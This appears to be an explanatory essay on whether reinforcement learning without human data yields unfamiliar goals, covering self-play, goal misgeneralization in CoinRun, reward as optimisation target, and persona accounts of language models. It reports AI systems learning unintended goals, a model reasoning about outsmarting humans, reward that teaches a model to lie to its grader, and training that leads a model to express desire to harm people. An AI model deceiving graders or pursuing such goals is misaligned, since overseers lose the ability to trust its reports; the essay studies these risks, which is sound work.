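Only the generator learned from a scalar reward. The learner, which produced all these test results, learned by prediction, as a language model does in pretraining. The experiment is therefore evidence that a network can acquire some general structure without human data, but not that reward alone can produce a general agent.

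Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, such as copying and repetition, from contingent information, such as the facts and symbols of a particular world. They think computing power can supply universal structure, but that contingent information has to come from contact with the world it describes. They don't propose self-play as a replacement for natural data. All their models had fewer than 25 million weights. Natural data also had a small influence on the training, because they chose the settings using errors on web text and DNA.

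Self-play can also come before ordinary pretraining. A model that started from the self-play weights needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish training, compared with 588 million for one that started from random weights. The difference in error between the two had narrowed considerably by the end. These token counts don't include the self-play itself.

### Training without new data is not training without a prior

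Names such as "zero data" can mislead, because many self-play methods for language models begin with a pretrained model. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes small programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model receives one reward for solving puzzles and another for writing puzzles that it solves only some of the time. This training uses no new human examples, but the main experiments start from Qwen2.5 models, which had already been trained on a vast amount of human text and code.

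The choice of pretrained model affected the result. A version of Qwen with extra training on code began this process worse at mathematics than the general version and ended slightly better. A Llama model put through the same process wrote in its reasoning that it aimed to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. This idea is common in fiction about AI, some of which was presumably in the model's pretraining data. Someone who believed that the system had no human prior might wrongly conclude that self-play had created the idea.

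*Language Self-Play for Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to ordinary instructions. One model alternates between writing demanding requests and answering them. It starts from a Llama model already trained to follow instructions, and its reward comes from another network that learned to score answers from examples of preferred and rejected ones. Human preferences can therefore influence training through both the reward and the starting weights.

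| Method | Starting weights | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random | Result under the rules of the game |
| Self-play with zero data | Random | Learner's progress (for the generator only) |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained | Running code and the model's success rate |
| Language Self-Play | Pretrained and instruction-trained | A network trained on preferences |

None of these methods uses new human examples of how to do the task, but only the first two start from weights not already trained on human data. Cowsik and colleagues name one earlier exception among language-model self-play studies, Poesia and colleagues' *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (2024).

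An agent can also acquire human habits after training begins. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes people. Similarly, an agent that starts from random weights, with no human prior, would still have to learn from human text if it earned rewards for using the internet.

### Codes that agents invent

Researchers have used signalling games to study whether agents that never encounter human language can develop a language through reward alone. A speaker network sees an object and sends symbols to a listener network, which has to identify the object. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and both networks get a reward if the listener is right.

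The networks often learn to communicate very well, but there is no reason for their code to match ours. With 64 objects and 64 symbols, there are about 10⁸⁹ ways to give each object its own symbol, and all of them earn the same reward.

The codes can also lack the structure of human language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues had one agent answer another's questions about objects that differed in colour, shape and style. With plenty of symbols available, the answering agent memorised a code for each object, which worked in training but failed on new combinations of these attributes. The agents developed something more like separate words for colours and shapes only when the researchers severely limited the vocabulary and erased the answering agent's memory between turns.

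In *Anti-Efficient Encoding in Emergent Communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained two neural networks, a speaker and a listener, to communicate. The speaker used its longest messages for the most frequent inputs, whereas people use short words for common things. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the training did not penalise length. When the researchers added a penalty, the code became more like human language in this respect.

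Pressures such as limited memory and the cost of speaking can produce some general features of language without human examples. The words themselves could have been different, so an agent has to learn them from people or text. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2017) combined a signalling game with ordinary training on labelled pictures, after which people could understand many of the agents' symbols. These experiments used small networks in simple games, so we can learn little from them about how a large system would think. But they are good evidence that agents can communicate successfully without a code that people can read.

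### What board games supplied

AlphaZero could learn without human data partly because board games have exact rules and an undisputed score, and can be simulated with little compute. Few other tasks have all three properties. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not progress from closed problems like these to open-ended ones.

A program can simulate chess exactly, but it can only approximate a patient or a company, and an agent may learn to exploit the simulation's errors. Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, say the world is far more complex than any simulator. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and want agents to keep learning from the world.

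Learning from the real world avoids a simulator's errors but is slower. If each attempt at a real task took a day and 1,000 agents worked in parallel, they would need 120 years to match the 44 million games of chess that AlphaZero played in nine hours. Agents that learn more from each attempt would need fewer attempts, and pretraining is currently the main way to make them do so. Silver and Sutton see some benefit in the delay, since the time physical experiments take may slow AI's self-improvement.

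The score is harder to replace. The rules of chess define checkmate, but "improve my fitness" has no such definition. Silver and Sutton suggest combining heart rate, sleep and steps taken. However, some heart drugs lower resting heart rate without improving fitness, so somebody has to notice the problem and change the reward. Their proposal relies on user feedback for this, which brings human judgement back into training, though in much smaller amounts than pretraining does.

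Formal mathematics is the domain most like a board game, because a proof checker applies exact rules quickly and nobody disputes its results. But the checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving, so a system could pass every check by proving trivial variations of 1 + 1 = 2. People wrote the olympiad problems on which AlphaProof earned a medal-level score.

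## Whether unfamiliar strategies imply unfamiliar goals

AlphaZero comes up in debates about AI risk because people want to know what goals future systems will have, yet its games are mostly evidence about strategies. The argument that leads from strategies to goals has five steps:

1. Without a human prior, reward produces unfamiliar strategies.
2. Training that produces unfamiliar strategies also produces unfamiliar goals.
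3. Today's language models have mostly familiar goals, because pretraining gave them a human prior.
4. Enough reinforcement learning will override that prior.
5. Pretrained models will therefore acquire unfamiliar goals.

Optimists can accept the first three steps. They deny the fourth and conclude that the goals of pretrained models will stay familiar.

The first step is only partly true, since self-play also led AlphaZero to known openings and the usual piece values. But the argument requires only some unfamiliar strategies, and AlphaZero has those. The problem is the inference from unfamiliar strategies to unfamiliar goals.

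### From strategies to goals

AlphaZero's unfamiliar strategies do not imply an unfamiliar goal. Its designers chose its goal and wrote it into both the value network's training target and the search. Training changed how AlphaZero wins, but what counts as a win is the same as for human players.

Suppose someone reversed the scoring after training, so that the checkmated player wins, without changing the network's weights. AlphaZero's search gets the results of finished games from the rules, so AlphaZero would play to get its own king mated once checkmate was within reach of the search. Earlier in the game, it would rely on its value network and keep building positions that were good under the old scoring. MuZero's search gets even the final result from its network, so MuZero would presumably play for a win under the old scoring until the last move. In ordinary chess, we couldn't tell the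 two programs' goals apart.

Marks and colleagues are right that AlphaZero's agency can't come from a simulated person, since AlphaZero never learned to simulate one. Their claim is about where the agency came from, and a system that learned nothing from human examples can still have a familiar goal, such as checkmate.

A value network could still learn to value something other than winning. KataGo, for example, overrates large rings of stones. This is better explained as a wrong forecast than as a goal of building rings, because KataGo loses the ring and then the game. The two can look alike because a value network outputs a single number, which doesn't separate what the network expects to happen from what the program is trying to achieve. An agent would give clearer evidence of a different goal if it stayed competent in new circumstances but used its skill for something its reward didn't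 measure.

### Agents that learned a different goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained several agents that fit this description. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of points. The agent learned from screen images, without human examples, over 200 million time steps of training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Its 100,000 training levels all had different layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

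The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A player who runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

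Langosco and colleagues found similar results in three other games:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | Choice between a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
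| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that show how many the player is carrying.

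Langosco and colleagues think an agent is likely to learn a substitute goal if it accompanies the reward throughout training and is easier to learn. The substitute may be easier to learn because it is simpler to recognise or because the agent achieves it more often, as with keys. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

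Like AlphaGo Zero, the CoinRun agent had both a policy and a value estimate. Both were trained on the same reward but came to favour different things, so it is hard to say exactly what goal the agent had. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times.

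Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent that earns low reward is pursuing a different goal or is merely incompetent. The test compares two explanations of the agent's path, that the agent was trying to reach some goal or that it was following a fixed rule that gives an action for each observation. If reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a mostly random path.

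However, the researchers constructed those paths by hand to illustrate the definition. They say the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in complex environments, and they didn't apply it to CoinRun. The claim that the CoinRun agent had a goal therefore rests on its competent behaviour in levels where the researchers had moved the coin. That is better evidence than AlphaZero's ordinary games can provide, but it doesn't show that the agent planned to reach the right-hand end or represented it as an aim.

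In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it elsewhere. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55% of those levels, it loses only 0.9% of the total reward (0.02 × 0.45). Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The maze agent, by contrast, kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

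These experiments support a weaker version of the argument's second step: agents trained from scratch can learn a goal their designers didn't intend, even when the reward is correct. But the goals aren't very alien, since running to the right and hoarding keys are easy for people to understand.

The experiments also don't show that the lack of human data caused the problem. If people had played the training levels, they would have run to the right and picked up the coin every time, and an agent that copied them couldn't have told whether they wanted the coin or just wanted to go right. Data from many other games, in which people go out of their way for coins, might have helped the agent tell the difference. Optimists expect pretraining to help language models infer what people want in a similar way.

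### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

An agent might also come to pursue the reward signal instead of the coin or the end of the level. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect this by default. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between reward and completing the task.

Turner thinks of reward as something that changes an agent, not something the agent wants. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins then, so training strengthens the computations that led it to put the rubbish there. It had no thoughts about the button, so training can't have strengthened any. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. It might even have a reason not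 to, because pressing the button could make it care less about rubbish.

Turner argues that although training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the rewarded object is the only red one, training favours agents that pursue red objects as much as agents that pursue reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to pursue a location that had always gone with the reward.

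According to Turner, proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward don't settle the matter, because they assume that the learner explores every option. In the real world, an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which include PPO. Unlike these methods, AlphaZero's search explicitly looks for moves with the best expected result. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero is evidence for gwern's view to the extent that its search maximises the game result, which is also its reward. But it can't show whether such a system would prefer reward to winning, because a chess move can only affect the score through the game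 itself.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which determines what a system learns, from a target state, which the system tries to bring about. Once an agent stops learning, the metric no longer changes it, but it can still pursue its target states. For AlphaZero, winning is both. In CoinRun, reaching the coin was the metric, but the agent's target seems to have been the right-hand end of the level.

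Pretraining complicates Turner's argument, and he wrote that he had not yet analysed its effect. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what a grader will accept, and those answers score well, then by Turner's account training should strengthen that reasoning. He says that people who eat pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may similarly come to care more about reward itself. Learning about reward from human text could therefore make a model more likely to pursue it.

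### What pretraining contributes before reward

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make the optimistic case in *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, as Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They think pretraining shapes a model's values before reward has much influence, and that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights, gives developers direct control over the circuitry behind a model's behaviour.

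R1-Zero's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, while the results that determined its rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits. If each token provided only one bit, pretraining supplied nearly three million times as much information. This suggests that reward could not have built a detailed set of human values from scratch. But most of the information from pretraining concerns words and facts, and choosing among characters a model has already learned takes few bits, about 20 to pick one out of a million. The rewards therefore contained plenty of information for selecting a bad character.

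According to *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, Pope and Belrose also argue that gradient descent would discourage a model from secretly planning to kill people, because it acts on the circuitry that such a plan requires. CoinRun shows a limit to this argument. Running to the right and pursuing the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favour either. Similarly, training pushes against a secret plan only if the plan affects what the model does in training or takes up capacity that the network could use better.

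The same forum post objects that parents don't have to specify all their values because a child is already disposed to want much of what they want, whereas an AI's developers can't rely on this. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* makes the related objection that a model may understand perfectly well what people want and still care about something that only coincides with it in training. When the model's circumstances and abilities change, pursuing that thing may no longer produce what people want, just as birth control let people have sex without reproducing.

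Yudkowsky and Soares go further and question whether pretraining gives a model human goals at all. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She has to keep track of how each one talks, which she would do worse if she were drunk, and playing one of them wouldn't make her drunk. They think a language model likewise predicts angry or kind people without becoming angry or kind. People can use their own brains as a model of someone else's because all human brains are alike, but a language model can't do this.

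Marks and colleagues reply, in effect, that the simulated character matters more than the underlying model if the character determines what the system does. Pretrained models have learned to simulate many people who pursue goals in varied circumstances. Training can probably adapt this ability more easily than it can build a new one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for arms, wings and flippers. Researchers have also found signs of such reuse inside models. One study identified a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it behaves like the Assistant. The same direction already existed in the pretrained version, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

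This evidence doesn't refute the actress comparison, because an actress would also reuse what she knew about drunks. Marks and colleagues therefore discuss what models do when they aren't playing the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. If the model were using the Assistant to hide its own goals, it might have shown some sign of them here, but it showed none.

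In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a message in which a user announced a coin flip. The user would ask a harmless probability question if the coin landed heads, and request help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained version usually gave each outcome about 50%. Post-training had changed how the model continued the user's text as well as the Assistant's, though the preference it introduced is easy for people to understand.

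Reward could also add a goal without replacing the human-like characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that learns to switch to whichever character will hold a user's attention longest. Each character sounds human and none has engagement as a goal, but the system as a whole pursues it. They expect such a mechanism to be simple and its goal to be fairly predictable from the training. Researchers who examined only the current character could still miss it.

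### Whether reward can outgrow imitation

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He sees two workable ways for an AI to found successful companies or invent new sciences, which random actions would almost never achieve. It can imitate people who know how, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. He calls the second approach consequentialism.

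Byrnes says that consequentialism leads to ruthlessness by default because it favours any means that works, whereas imitation doesn't because most of the people a model imitates aren't ruthless. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. If that continues, he expects them to stay too close to what people already know to become superintelligent, and a different kind of AI to become superintelligent first. If developers find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, he expects it to involve consequentialism and make them ruthless too.

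Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on unfamiliar strategies implying unfamiliar goals. A ruthless system might achieve a familiar goal, such as making people happy, by drugging them. AlphaZero is relevant to his argument because it will play any legal move that helps it win. The rules of chess keep this harmless, and Byrnes is content for ruthless programs to play chess or design chips.

In a comment below the post, he explains how the influence of pretraining might fade. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years. To make scientific progress as humanity did, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he thinks errors would accumulate unless they chose based on what worked. Over the centuries, the ideas they kept would replace what they had learned from people.

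Another commenter, who argues for the optimists without fully agreeing with them, replies that people also choose ideas by their results but have social instincts that restrain them. The commenter suggests that a model that imitated how people learn might keep those instincts. Byrnes answers that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not well enough to apply it to an entirely new subject.

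Byrnes may also separate imitation and consequentialism too sharply. On Marks and colleagues' account, a model that learns to simulate people also learns to simulate their planning, so it could pursue outcomes through a human-like character. That character could be ruthless, as some people are, but it wouldn't have to be.

Byrnes published his post three months before an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The proof suggests that language models can go further beyond existing knowledge than he expected, or that reinforcement learning already contributes more than he thought. But people chose the problem and developed the tools the model used, so the result is very different from centuries of unsupervised progress.

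### What the disagreement depends on

A simplified model of reinforcement learning helps to show what would have to be true for each side to be right. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of every behaviour by exp(ηr), where r is its average reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After n rounds, the odds of behaviour a against behaviour b are

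starting odds × exp(nη[r(a) − r(b)])

With starting odds of 1 to 10,000, a reward advantage of 0.01 and a step size of 1, the rarer behaviour catches up after about 920 rounds. This illustrates the pessimists' point about quantity, that a small advantage can outweigh a strong prior if training lasts long enough. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo mentions in his comment on Marks and colleagues' post, the effect becomes significant as reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining.

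Marks and colleagues agree that much more post-training could create agency that doesn't come from any character. Their impression, which they didn't measure, is that the persona account did not become a noticeably worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also cite conflicting evidence about how much training can add to a pretrained model. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in one study, but in another, small models seemed to acquire new abilities from training on difficult chess puzzles.

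With an anchor, further training eventually stops changing the odds. Under the anchoring rule from the Diplomacy work, with λ at 0.1, the same advantage of 0.01 raises odds of 1 to 10,000 only to about 1 to 9,000, however long training continues. This limit holds only if the reference policy stays fixed, which it didn't for R1-Zero. An anchor also preserves behaviour only in the situations where training applies it, and different goals can produce the same behaviour in those situations.

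This is why the variety of training tasks matters. If two goals always lead to equally rewarded actions in training, their odds never change in the simplified model, and prior tendencies determine which goal the system ends up with. In CoinRun, the network's bias towards simple solutions seems to have led it to run to the right. In a language model, the human prior could lead to the goal that a helpful person would have. In real training, however, chance can shift the balance between equally rewarded behaviours, as happened when the Diplomacy programs drifted away from human conventions in self-play.

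More variety makes it more likely that the two goals will earn different rewards. Training on 100,000 different layouts had not been enough for the CoinRun agent, because the coin was at the end of the level in every one. More variety helped because the goal its designers wanted then earned more reward. If a different goal earns more, variety helps the system learn that goal instead.

A reward that looks sensible can still favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a hard task succeed 5% of the time, and a grader catches 90% of false claims of success. If a success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, an honest attempt earns 0.05 on average and a false claim earns 0.1. The model would learn to lie, although the grader is usually right. Byrnes describes this as turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". A reward of 0.2 for admitting failure would make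 honesty earn more than lying.

People often lie for advantage, so a bad reward can do harm without creating an unfamiliar goal. It may select a worse character from the human-like characters the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a desire to harm people, presumably because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.
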